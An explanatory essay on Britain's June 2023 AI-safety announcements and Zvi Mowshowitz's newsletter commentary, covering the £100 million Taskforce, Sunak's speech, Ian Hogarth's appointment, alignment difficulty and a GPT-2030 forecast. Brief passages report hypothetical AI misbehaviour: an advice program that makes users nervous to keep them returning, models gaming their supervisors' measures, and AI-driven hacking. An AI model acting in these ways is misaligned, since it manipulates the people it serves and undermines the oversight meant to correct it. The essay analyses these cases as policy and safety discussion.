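# Britain's turn to AI safety in June 2023, as reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's "AI #16: AI in the UK"

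## What did the British government announce, and how did it differ from what it had said before?

In June 2023 the British government under Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak announced that it would host the first global summit on AI safety. It also began to describe a £100 million AI programme as spending on safety. That spring it had talked about AI mainly as a source of growth and better public services. Zvi Mowshowitz, an American who writes a weekly newsletter on AI and the danger that it might kill everyone, named his mid-June issue "AI #16: AI in the UK" after the news, though he had some doubts about it.

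The £100 million was for the Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a general-purpose AI system trained on very large amounts of data. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and British officials in 2023 mostly meant those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A system's capabilities are what it can do, and "capabilities work" makes systems more powerful rather than safer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do and what dangers it poses.

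Some people use "safety" to refer mainly to extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans. Mowshowitz uses "mundane safety" for protection against harms short of that, such as bias, errors and misuse. Critics call it "safety-washing" when someone presents work that mainly advances AI as if it were safety work.

### March and April: growth, trust and adoption

On 29 March 2023 ministers presented their AI policy to Parliament in a white paper, a formal statement of government plans. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) set out five principles: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators would apply these, each in its own field, with no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators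 later to have "due regard" to the principles, but were willing to drop it if the system worked without it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, argued in the foreword that legislating too early could place undue burdens on businesses.

The plan was to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot. Asking it to summarise a long article carries very different risks from asking it for medical advice, so the rules should depend on the task. This approach is reasonable for most AI products, but it doesn't suit a danger that comes from the model itself, however it is used, which is the kind of danger ministers would be discussing by the end of May.

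Roberts, Babuta and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom*, traced the approach back to 2018, when the government agreed with a House of Lords committee that blanket rules for AI would be inappropriate. They saw merits in the approach, because each regulator knows its own sector and guidance is quicker to change than a statute. But they thought that central government's growing push to promote innovation by weakening checks would undermine the regulators' work, and that this risk was highest for general-purpose systems, which are used in many sectors. They warned that Britain, on the course it had set, might become "a reluctant follower, rather than a global leader".

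The government had already planned the Taskforce. Donelan's statement to Parliament, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper* (2023), described it as a joint team of government and industry that would find the right interventions and investments "to ensure the UK builds its capability".

On 24 April, Sunak and Donelan promised the Taskforce £100 million in start-up funding in a government press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. They modelled it on the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic. The Taskforce would invest the money in "foundation model infrastructure and public service procurement" to create openings for British firms, and the government expected the first pilots in public services within six months. The investment would also build "sovereign" capability, meaning capability under national control, so that public services could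 benefit from these models. Most of the reasons the government gave were economic. It said that wide adoption of such systems could triple the growth rate of national productivity, and it cited forecasts that the technology would add 7 per cent to global GDP over a decade.

Safety was fairly prominent in the April release too. The headline was about helping Britain "build and adopt next generation of safe AI", and the government also wanted the country to be a "global standard bearer for AI safety". Donelan called safety and reliability the greatest capability Britain could develop, and said the Taskforce would prioritise them. She argued that the public and business would then trust the technology enough to adopt it. In this account, safety was a condition for selling and using AI, much as it is for cars or medicines.

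### May: the companies and the extinction statement

According to the technology news site Verdict, Sunak's public position shifted in May, when he called for "guardrails" on AI at the G7 summit in Hiroshima. On 24 May he met the heads of the three leading companies in Downing Street: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. In a joint statement, published by the UK government as *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Sunak put his name to this wording, though it is not a direct quotation from him, and the statement gives no view on how likely an existential threat was.

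The same communiqué describes the Taskforce in terms somewhere between the April version and the June one. Sunak spoke of advancing British AI capability and improving public services, and the three chief executives agreed to work with the Taskforce "to deliver this". One further sentence gave the Taskforce the job of advancing approaches to AI safety that would inform international ones. Public services came before safety, but safety now had an international purpose beyond winning the trust of customers at home.

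Six days later, on 30 May, the same three chief executives signed a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. It called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists as signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists in the world, and executives from Microsoft and Google. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The statement proposed no policy and gave no estimate of the risk. It mattered because of who signed it, which made it hard to maintain that only people with no experience of building AI were worried.

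Sanchez-Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, wrote in early June that such claims seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action. But the communiqué that mentioned "existential threats" came out before the extinction statement, so the change appears to have been a little more gradual. The statement may have hastened it but did not begin it.

A less flattering account of the government's interest in AI comes from a press report quoted in *AI #15* (Mowshowitz, 2023), the issue before the one on Britain. An unnamed government adviser said that officials had given Sunak a list of advanced technologies in which Britain might take a leading part in setting international standards, and that he chose AI over semiconductors and space. The account is second-hand and comes from one anonymous person, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily. If true, it explains why the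 government chose AI but not why it turned to safety, since it could just as well have sought to lead on adoption, as it was doing in April.

By early June the British press was covering the subject widely, though not always accurately. *The Times* interviewed Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on setting up the Taskforce, and wrote in the headline that the world had two years to save itself. Clifford objected that this was not his view. He had said, as quoted in *AI #15*, that nobody knows when AI will be smarter than people, and that two years was at "the most bullish end of the spectrum".

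### June: a summit, a speech and £54 million for research

The government announced the summit on 7 June, while Sunak was in Washington. According to the press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, governments, technology companies and researchers would meet there to agree on ways of assessing and tracking the most serious risks from AI. Participants would consider those risks, "including frontier systems", and discuss how countries could work together to reduce them. The release referred directly to the experts who had warned the week before that AI might endanger humanity as pandemics or nuclear weapons do, and it included welcoming statements from Hassabis and Amodei. But it also promoted trade, announcing that the American software company Palantir would make Britain its European base for AI development. And it still described the Taskforce much as the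 government had in April, as a body to "help build and adopt the next generation of safe AI".

Sunak met President Joe Biden the next day, 8 June. The Japan Times (2023), citing unnamed sources, reported that as well as hosting a summit, Sunak wanted a future global AI regulator to be based in London. Reporters asked why a country the size of the United States would listen to a "mid-sized nation". According to Verdict, Sunak replied, "That mid-size country happens to be a global leader in AI," and added that it would be hard to find a Western country outside the United States with more expertise and talent. He also claimed that Britain had a good record of balancing innovation against safety.

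Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported critics' argument that Britain had less influence outside the European Union and had been left out when American and EU officials met in Sweden in May to discuss AI rules. Sunak's answer, that Britain had expertise, does not really meet this criticism. Expertise qualifies a country to host a conference or test a model, but companies follow a country's rules because they want to sell in its market, and the EU's market was far larger. Sunak's claim to leadership was strongest in bringing governments together and in knowing how the systems worked, which required the least of other governments.

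On Monday 12 June, Sunak opened London Tech Week, an industry conference, and the government's description of the Taskforce changed. In *PM London Tech Week speech*, Sunak (2023) said that with the Taskforce's £100 million, Britain was "dedicating more funding to AI safety than any other government". The UK government's accompanying release, *PM urges tech leaders to grasp generational opportunities and challenges of AI* (2023), described the Taskforce as leading on "cutting-edge AI safety in the UK".

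In the same passage, Sunak made his most important announcement for people worried about AI. He said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety work. This would help Britain design better evaluations and learn more about the benefits and dangers of these systems. Outsiders who test a model before its release may find a dangerous ability while the company can still do something about it. But the commitment was voluntary, and Sunak's wording did not quite promise access before release. "Early" access suggests it, though a company could give "priority" access to a model already on sale. He also did not say which models the promise covered, how long testers would have, whether they could examine a model's inner workings or only put questions to it, or what would happen if they found something bad.

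Sunak then compared the summit to the annual UN climate conferences and said he wanted Britain to be "not just the intellectual home but the geographical home" of global AI safety regulation. This was an odd ambition for a government that had decided ten weeks earlier against creating an AI regulator or law of its own. The June announcements did not change that decision.

The next day brought a reminder of how small £100 million was. Tony Blair, the former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservatives, published a joint plan for British AI policy. Blair and Hague (2023), in *A New National Purpose*, welcomed the Taskforce but pointed out that its funding came to less than a tenth of Google DeepMind's annual budget. They wanted the government to review the sum urgently, to have the head of the Taskforce report directly to the prime minister, and to shield it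 from the usual Treasury procedures. They also wanted:

- an increase in Britain's publicly funded computing power ten times larger than the one the government had planned, with an "exascale" machine (one that performs a billion billion calculations a second) within a year instead of by 2026;
- at least £2 billion a year for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a new public body that funds ambitious research, with no requirement to spend it on AI;
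- a new national laboratory, provisionally named Sentinel, to "test, understand and control" AI.

Sentinel was the proposal closest to the concerns of the extinction statement. Its scientists would develop ways to interrogate and contain advanced systems, work out which evaluations were worth running, and keep some of them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. Companies might share the details of their models voluntarily at first, and later because the law required it. Blair and Hague hoped that within five years Sentinel would become the "brain" of an international regulator modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. They wanted it to assess frontier capabilities without advancing them unless safety improved too. This would have been difficult in practice, because they also wanted the laboratory to stay close to the cutting edge and to design new kinds of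 AI that people could control more easily.

By their figures, Britain had 1.3 per cent of the combined power of the world's 500 largest supercomputers, less than Finland or Italy. Under current plans, the British state in 2026 would own roughly as much computing power as OpenAI had needed to train a single model, GPT-4, in 2022. Britain's standing in AI depended heavily on DeepMind, which belonged to Google, so most of the expertise Sunak had boasted of in Washington, though real, did not work for the British government.

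On 14 June Chloe Smith, by then technology secretary, announced another £54 million at London Tech Week, as set out in the UK government's *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The largest part, £31 million, went to a consortium led by the University of Southampton for research on "responsible and trustworthy AI" across universities, business and the public sector. Another £2 million paid for 42 feasibility studies in companies, on tools for assessing qualities such as fairness, privacy and security. The rest is harder to connect with the title. £8 million went to two research fellowships, for work that included drug and food design and medical imaging. The remaining £13 million went to 13 projects on climate and the environment, including virtual power plants at Durham, woodland planting at Exeter and the breeding of miscanthus, a grass grown for fuel, at Aberystwyth.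 These may all have been good projects, but few people worried about extinction would have called the climate and environment work safety research, and even the Southampton money was for a broad programme on AI's place in society.

### One sum, two descriptions

The £54 million was at least new. The £100 million was the April money again, and the two accounts of it differ as follows.

| | 24 April | 12 June |
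|---|---|---|
| Amount | £100 million, "initial" | £100 million |
| Main use | Infrastructure for foundation models; procurement for public services | "Cutting edge safety research" |
| Reason for safety work | Public and business trust, and so wider adoption | Warnings from AI's pioneers, up to "the most extreme risks of all" |
| Public services | A main destination of the money, with pilots within six months | A separate part of the strategy, with no stated link to the £100 million |
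| National capability | "Sovereign" capability, built with this money | A separate heading, with £900 million for computing and £2.5 billion for quantum technology |
| The AI companies | Industry experts join the Taskforce | Three named companies promise access to their models |

The words "procurement" and "sovereign" do not appear in the speech or the release of 12 June. Only five days earlier, on 7 June, the government was still using its old description of the Taskforce. In those five days it announced no additional funds for the Taskforce, published no revised budget and did not withdraw its plan to spend on public services. On 18 June it named the investor Ian Hogarth as chair. The announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, put safety research first, but the Taskforce was still to "help build UK capabilities in foundation models".

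This makes Sunak's boast about outspending every other government hard to accept as stated. He counted the whole £100 million as safety funding, including whatever part the Taskforce would spend on the infrastructure and procurement announced seven weeks earlier. Britain may well have been ahead anyway, since governments were spending very little on AI safety in 2023, but Sunak gave no figures for other countries, so listeners couldn't check his claim from the speech.

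The change may have been more than a new label. The access promise was new, and it makes much more sense for a body that tests models than for one that buys software for hospitals. The Taskforce had no chair yet and had hardly begun to spend, so ministers could still change their minds about its work. Blair and Hague, who were well placed to know, wrote on 13 June that its actual investments were still "unclear at this stage".

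Ministers could also have quoted Donelan's April phrase, "safety and reliability", to argue that they had put safety first all along, but the phrase was broad enough to include ordinary product safety, such as that of a hospital's diagnostic tool. The Taskforce could have spent the entire £100 million on that kind of safety without addressing the risk described in the statement that Hinton, Bengio and the three chief executives signed in May.

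## What did AI #16 report, and why did it doubt the British news?

Mowshowitz had a following long before he wrote about AI. In *Bet on it*, an interview about professional gambling, trading and AI, the podcast host Patrick McKenzie recalled him being a big name in the card game Magic: The Gathering more than 25 years earlier. McKenzie suggested "public intellectual" as a job description, and Mowshowitz accepted it and added "rogue journalist about AI".

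Mowshowitz publishes the newsletter on Substack and copies it to LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Each issue has dozens of short items, each a link or quotation with his comment, under headings that recur from week to week. "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" collects useful things people have done with AI, and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility" collects the failures. Later sections include one on regulation and two titled "People Are Worried About AI Killing Everyone" and "Other People Are Not As Worried About AI Killing Everyone". He writes fast, and he warns subscribers on the newsletter's page, TheZvi, that he often makes corrections after posting.

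Mowshowitz is quite cheerful about AI in the short run, and in AI #16 he calls himself "highly optimistic" about its effect on work as long as capabilities stay modest. He fears artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, and the smarter systems he expects to follow it. The issue also discusses a paper by the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell that tells several stories of AI going wrong. In one, an advice program learns to make its users nervous so that they come back for more advice. Mowshowitz thought society could cope with problems like this because somebody would notice the fault and fix it. He took another story, the "production web", much more seriously. In it, companies hand more and more decisions to profit-seeking AI systems. Everyone gains at first, but the side effects build up until they are fatal, without anyone intending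 it. A programme to make chatbots fairer or more reliable does little to prevent this.

### The doubts about Britain

AI #16 opens with a quite warm assessment of Britain. Mowshowitz thought almost any country would be wise, even for selfish reasons, to take part in sensible AI regulation and to attract AI businesses. Britain had more reason than most. Its economy was struggling, but it had London, Oxford, Cambridge and DeepMind, and it had left the European Union, whose regulatory regime he called "absolutely bonkers". Sunak was trying to take this opportunity, but Mowshowitz could not tell whether the effort would end as "yet another capabilities push" or bring real progress on safety.

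Mowshowitz explains his doubts further down, under the heading "AI in the UK". He wrote that Sunak had announced £100 million for AI safety, then qualified this with "Kind of." The proposal led with "foundation model infrastructure", so he presumed that "the vast majority of this money" would go on the capabilities of frontier models. The safety work it did include seemed to him almost entirely mundane. It was early, and he didn't treat the lack of clear signs as conclusive, but he called it "a very bad sign". He also did a "quick survey" of a 14 June announcement, almost certainly Chloe Smith's £54 million for trustworthy AI, and found only mundane safety and no awareness of extinction risk.

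He also noted that James Phillips, a former government science adviser, had called for AI to become Britain's "new national purpose", with a budget above 2 billion a year. This was probably the Tony Blair Institute's *New National Purpose*, the plan by Blair and Hague. If so, Mowshowitz left out its most relevant proposal, the Sentinel laboratory for testing and controlling advanced AI. The plan was advice to ministers, who had not adopted it.

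People were making fun of Sunak for talking about the potential of Web3, a loose name for internet services built on the technology behind cryptocurrencies. Sunak's remarks puzzled Mowshowitz until he decided they were "fluff said to appease Andreessen Horowitz", an American venture-capital firm that invests in cryptocurrency. He wrote that he would have done the same as prime minister. Others joked that Britain was a third wheel to America and China. Mowshowitz disagreed. He saw only one great power in AI and put Britain, if anything, ahead of China. He also thought the ranking mattered little if the aim was to get countries to agree on safety.

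He then imagined a scenario in which people warn of extinction, Britain holds a conference and then invests a bit in capabilities, and its safety work deals only with mundane risks. He thought this was "the natural or default outcome", though not inevitable, and not yet a fair description.

### How well the inference holds up

The phrase about infrastructure comes from the release of 24 April, which was more than seven weeks old. Other parts of that release also support him. In it, the UK government described the Taskforce as "responsible for accelerating the UK's capability" in this kind of AI. It also gave the Taskforce a role in steering the much larger sum for computing, around £900 million, to strengthen British capability in foundation models. The safety work was to take place "both at a scientific and commercial level" and to encourage businesses to adopt AI, which makes it mundane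 safety almost by definition.

The inference from "infrastructure" to frontier capabilities is weaker. The same sentence of the release also set money aside for public service procurement, and a hospital buying a chatbot does not make the best models more powerful. Safety researchers also need computers. A sum smaller than a tenth of Google DeepMind's yearly budget was unlikely to advance the frontier much. A safer inference from the April text was that most of the money would go on adopting AI.

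Sunak's speech of 12 June is a bigger problem. In it, he gave the pioneers' warnings of "the most extreme risks of all" as his reason for leading on safety, put safety research first among the three parts of his strategy, and announced the companies' promise of access. Mowshowitz evidently knew some of the speech, because he quotes a slightly altered version of the line about making Britain the "geographical home" of AI safety regulation. But his comments don't address the extreme risks or the access.

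Still, parts of the speech supported Mowshowitz's doubts. Sunak never said "extinction" or "existential", so his listeners had to work out what the most extreme risks were. He also summed up all three parts as "our strategy for safe AI", so the phrase covered saving teachers time on lesson plans and getting patients quicker diagnoses. Because the government used "safe" so loosely here, it is reasonable to ask what it meant by the word elsewhere.

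The £54 million is little evidence about the Taskforce either way. The UK government was paying it through UK Research and Innovation, the state body that funds science. That body's chief executive wanted AI "that is useful, trustworthy and trusted". Smith announced the money alongside a strategy for geographical data and a £50 million pilot for new kinds of research partnership. It looks like ordinary science spending by a different body from the one Mowshowitz was worried about.

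The law firm Stephenson Harwood (2023) read the same week differently. In *UK's regulatory approach to AI continues to shift*, it saw Sunak's speech as part of a move away from putting innovation first and towards greater regulation. That goes too far, since Sunak proposed no law or regulator. Mowshowitz was right that the April plan was not a plan to prevent extinction, but he was wrong to give it more weight than the prime minister's speech that same week.

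### Brussels, Washington and the companies

Mowshowitz was no less critical of other governments. On 14 June the European Parliament voted by 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions, for its version of the AI Act, which it would then negotiate with the member states and the European Commission. Members had lengthened the lists of banned and high-risk uses and added safety and transparency rules for foundation models, according to the law firm K&L Gates (2023), in *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*. The banned uses included social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or personal characteristics, according to Alzheimer Europe (2023), in *European Parliament adopts negotiating position on Artificial Intelligence Act*.

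Mowshowitz had some sympathy for another ban, on emotion-recognition systems, because he thought it was aimed at employers who use AI to check that their staff are cheerful enough. But he had no idea how the developer of a foundation model would assess the model's risks to the environment and democracy, as the rules required. He doubted that the European approach would do much to stop bad uses of AI while encouraging good ones.

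On the same day in Washington, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill about Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from lawsuits over what their users post. Hawley's office said in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (2023) that the shield would not cover claims based on generative AI, such as those over faked images of real people. Mowshowitz wrote one sentence about the bill, remarking that both senators had already heard "in plain language" that Section 230 did not apply to AI. Opponents later blocked the bill on the Senate floor, according to *Hawley's Bipartisan AI Bill to Empower Parents to Hold Big Tech Accountable*, also from Hawley's office.

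He spent longer on Anthropic's *Charting a path to AI accountability*, a summary of the company's advice to an agency of the US Commerce Department. Anthropic wanted governments to:

- pay for research on evaluations, including tests for deception and for the ability to act autonomously;
- set a risk threshold, and halt the release of any model that exceeds it without sufficient safeguards;
- keep a confidential register of large training runs, which developers would have to enter before training starts;
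- require outside "red teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, before release;
- make clear which kinds of cooperation on safety competition law allows.

Mowshowitz found most of this hard to argue with, and he was enthusiastic about the last point. But he noted that a developer whose model crossed the threshold would only have to "determine appropriate safeguards", not bring the risk back below the threshold. He also expected the register to record large training runs without limiting them.

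Mowshowitz objected most to the passage on auditors, the outsiders who would check the models. Anthropic wanted them to carry out "robust but lightweight assessments that catch threats without undermining US competitiveness". He called this a "huge red flag" because it sounded to him like a request for audits that would find nothing. He was a little unfair, because he left out "robust" and the part about catching threats, and auditors can run a light test on every model. But a test for deception may need weeks of work and deep access, and a company that asks in advance for light audits has given itself a reason to refuse more thorough ones. This mattered for Britain too, because Anthropic was one of the three companies that had just promised it access.

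Mowshowitz was more critical of Google DeepMind, another of the three. Its chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, described the company's approach to safety in an interview, and he complained that none of it had anything to do with "us not dying". He was troubled that extinction risk didn't come up in the interview, even to be dismissed. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis, had signed the extinction statement about two weeks before.

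Business leaders outside the AI industry had also begun to talk about the danger. Mowshowitz linked to Matt Egan's CNN story *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, about a survey at a Yale University event for chief executives. Egan reported that 34 per cent of them said AI could destroy humanity in ten years and 8 per cent said five. The other 58 per cent said it could never happen and that they were "not worried".

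The 42 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. Only 119 executives answered, so it represents about fifty people, and Fortune (2023) described the event as invitation-only. These executives said that AI had the potential to destroy humanity, but didn't say how likely this was. Also, none of the answers in the press reports fits someone who expects the danger in thirty years.

A second question asked whether the potential catastrophe was overstated, and 58 per cent said no. If the same people answered both questions, at least 16 per cent thought both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the catastrophe was not overstated. Mowshowitz reasonably asked, "Overstated by who?"

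### How hard is alignment?

The dispute over mundane safety depends partly on how hard it is to align AI, or make it reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, had shared a cartoon that shows this difficulty as a range. Alignment might be about as hard as building a steam engine or as hard as the Apollo moon programme. It might also be as hard as P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had then been open for half a century, or it might be impossible. Each person can draw a curve over this range, highest at the difficulty they think most likely.

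Which research is worth doing depends on how hard alignment is. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" trains a model to criticise and correct its own answers using a written set of principles. If alignment is easier than the Apollo program, careful work on methods like this could be enough. If it is much harder, the same work may mislead people into trusting a dangerous system, and it also makes AI more useful, which attracts more money.

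Mowshowitz liked the approach but thought the sample curves were far too confident and too smooth. He expected a few sharp spikes, because a method tends either to work in principle or to fail however well people carry it out. A method might depend, for example, on whether anyone can express human values in plain English well enough for an AI to follow them, or on whether language models can supervise one another over many rounds without learning to satisfy the measure instead of its purpose.

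Mowshowitz described his views as close to those of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk who expects alignment to be extremely hard. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that alignment would prove easy, and he considered that case worth preparing for. He expected researchers to solve many short-term reliability problems in today's systems, but with methods that had very little chance of working on AGI. So a British programme of mundane safety did not reassure him, even as a first step.

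Mowshowitz also argued that alignment in this sense is only half the task. In his first phase, people have to get AGI to do what they tell it, or to follow a set of principles, on the first try. In the second, they have to use that AGI to reach a stable situation, despite commercial competition and people who think badly or don't care. The solution to the first phase limits what is possible in the second. A perfectly obedient AI, for instance, would still leave open the question of whom it obeys. He compared this to a game in which a player survives the first act but has no resources left for the second.

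### A forecast for 2030

Mowshowitz called it "what passes for a quiet week" for AI capabilities. On 13 June OpenAI cut the price of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4, by 25 per cent. It cut the price of a model for comparing and searching texts by 75 per cent, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI announces new generative text features for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *13th June 2023*, was more excited by a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that could take in 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) at once, four times as many as before, at a tenth of GPT-4's price. OpenAI also let developers describe functions in their own software to a model, which could then output a request for the software to run one. This made it easier to build AI that takes actions as well as answering questions.

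In *What will GPT-2030 look like?*, published the week before, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2023) tried to predict where such progress would lead. He thought people usually underestimate fast-moving fields like AI because they start with the systems they know and add whatever improvements feel reasonable. Instead, he measured past rates of progress and extended them to 2030. He expected "GPT-2030", a hypothetical language model with the abilities this method predicts, to be superhuman at programming, hacking and mathematics, and to work about five times as fast as a person.

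Steinhardt estimated that a company that trained a model in 2030 could use the same computers to run many copies of it, which could do 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months at five times human speed. He started from GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020. The computation used to train it would have been enough to run it for about 3,400 years at the speed of human thought. He expected training in 2030 to use some 33,000 times as much computation. The best size for a model usually grows with the square root of the computation used to train it, and a bigger model takes more computation to run. The years of work therefore grow by the square root of 33,000, or about 180, which gives roughly 620,000. GPT-3 was also about four times too large for the computation used to train it, which raises the figure to 2.5 million. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million to allow for a shortage of training data, and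 gave a range of 400,000 to 10 million years.

He thought such a system could automate almost all research in mathematics, because the work needs no physical experiments and it is clear when somebody has proved a theorem. As a test, he imagined giving five theorems, picked at random from a combinatorics journal, to the model and to the mathematics faculty of the University of California, San Diego. He gave the model a 50 per cent chance of proving more of them, and faster, than the median mathematician there.

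Hacking was his most direct example of misuse. A model can easily check whether an attack has worked, and it could practise on open-source code before attacking anyone else's system.

He expected lack of autonomy to hold the system back. His "very rough" guess was that GPT-2030 would work for the equivalent of several human days before somebody had to reset or redirect it. If it ran at five times human speed, it would need a person to step in every few hours. In machine learning, it would run experiments and write them up, while researchers chose the direction and judged the results. A graduate student might have as much help as a professor with several strong students had in 2023, though the write-ups could be unreliable.

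Mowshowitz's first thought was that Steinhardt's GPT-2030 described a surprisingly slow 2027. He expected people to find many ways to improve AI besides adding data and computing power. A reader of Steinhardt's article also argued that if GPT-2030 would greatly speed up AI research, its predecessors in 2027 would already speed it up a good deal, so GPT-2030 would arrive before 2030. The reader noticed that Steinhardt had discussed the misuse of such a system but not the possibility that it would turn against people.

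## How did people worried about AI risk react, and what did Ian Hogarth's appointment change?

Some people who feared extinction were more hopeful than Mowshowitz. Hauke Hillebrandt converted the £100 million to dollars for the title of his LessWrong post, *UK PM: $125M for AI safety* (2023), and argued that readers could help make the title true. He accepted that the government had stressed capabilities as well as safety, but wrote that Sunak had described the money that morning as being for safety. Hillebrandt wanted people to quote Sunak, praise the spending in newspaper articles and urge other governments to follow, until the safety interpretation was "locked in".

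He hoped this would start a "race to the top" between countries. Every country benefits from safety research whoever funds it, so each is tempted to let others pay, and public comparisons might shame them into contributing. His example was American criticism of Germany for spending less than 2 per cent of GDP on defence. The example is not very encouraging, because by his own account Germany replied that the United States should first meet the foreign aid target.

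Hillebrandt probably added the mention of Hogarth as the Taskforce's leader after first publishing the post. The post's "this morning" fits Sunak's speech of 12 June, but the government didn't announce Hogarth's appointment until 18 June. The same sentences about Hogarth and Matt Clifford also appear in a reply further down the thread. The commenter who received that reply answered that "those names" were "at least a bit of an update", which suggests that the post didn't yet include them.

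That commenter had begun by asking why anyone would present the announcement as good news. To this commenter, Britain seemed to be paying to scale up AI systems and join a global arms race, and its talk of safety looked like "mostly straightforward safety-washing". Another commenter found only safety "for commercial purposes", and wrote that if the government was serious about extinction, it should at least promise not to publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of any model it built. Like Mowshowitz, these commenters seem to have relied on the April announcement. Jordan Pieters (2023) had read it in much the same way the day after it came out, in *UK Government announces £100 million in funding for Foundation Model Taskforce*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Pieters thought the main motive was economic growth.

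Hillebrandt agreed that the first announcement "read like AI safety washing", and said this was why he wanted people to act. He also argued that even if the Taskforce did speed up AI, it would not do so by much, because its funding was about half a per cent of the $21 billion that he said investors had put into AGI companies that year. The same sum could matter far more to safety, he thought, because so few people worked on it. But this doesn't address the worry about an arms race, since a government that joins a race may encourage others to speed up however little it spends.

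The thread then turned to whether a worried leader makes an organisation safe. The first critic wished this were a reliable sign, but wrote that history had "really hammered it in" that it was not. People who fear extinction might join a project that speeds up AI for several reasons:

- to gain money, power or reputation that they could use later;
- to limit the damage from inside;
- because they think a little acceleration is the best policy that politicians will accept;
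- because they think faster progress is safer, for instance because it leaves others less time to do harm with AI.

All four fit a Taskforce led by Hogarth. The critic added that treating such people's involvement as an endorsement makes it harder for them to join a bad project to limit the damage.

Another commenter gave OpenAI as the example, since Sam Altman had also shown that he knew about the dangers. In an essay that April, Hogarth had quoted Altman saying that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", and had named OpenAI as one of the two companies whose rivalry defined the race. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI, unlike the Taskforce, had investors and products to sell, though the Taskforce did have ministers who wanted economic growth.

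### Hogarth and "God-like AI"

Hogarth, who was 41, had studied engineering at Cambridge, where in 2005 he built a system that learned to label images of breast-cancer biopsies. He co-founded Songkick, a music-technology company, and later Plural, a venture-capital fund. He had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups, and since 2018 he had co-written the annual *State of AI* report.

Hogarth's essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, appeared in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. It opens at a dinner in London, where he asked a well-known researcher how far away AGI was. "It's possible from now onwards," the researcher replied. Hogarth acknowledged that other experts expected it to take decades. But he went home thinking about his four-year-old, and grew angry that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth.

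He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He thought it could lead to the "obsolescence or destruction of the human race". The computation used for the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and their abilities sometimes jumped in ways nobody had predicted. He and his co-author had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the leading companies in 2021. These researchers made up about 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and 7 per cent at OpenAI.

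Hogarth knew many of the people running these companies and did not think they were wicked. They believed that success would be hugely good for humanity, and that it would be better for them to succeed than for anyone else to. They also wanted a place in history. Investors rewarded whoever moved fastest, and he had found it hard to interest other investors in alignment. He wrote that many of the people building AI privately admitted they had no way to slow down together, and he believed they would welcome governments stepping in.

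He asked governments to:

- hold hearings and question AI leaders under oath about when they expected to build such systems;
- demand a complete record of the security problems found in testing, and evidence that the companies understood their own models;
- invite independent experts to cross-examine the companies;
- control access to the most advanced chips before the end of 2023, when he expected much larger models to be on the way.

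His most radical idea was "The Island", which he called a thought experiment. It would be illegal to try to build God-like AI anywhere except in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and researchers could release a system only once they had proved it safe. His real-world model was Cern, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva that many governments run together. Narrower AI would face lighter rules, like those for new medicines.

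The UK government gave Hogarth much less power than this would have needed. As a chair with a research budget, he could not summon executives, ration chips or ban anything. But he would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, which was most of what Blair and Hague had asked for five days earlier. The Taskforce would also have the "agility and delegated authority" of the Vaccine Taskforce, so he could make decisions without taking each one through the usual channels.

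Hogarth's investments were an obvious difficulty. He had disclosed in his essay that he was a small shareholder in Anthropic, which had promised the Taskforce access to its models. He agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them. The published terms did not require him to sell every AI investment, though officials promised regular checks as the Taskforce's work developed. He took no salary, according to TIME's profile *Ian Hogarth* (September 2023).

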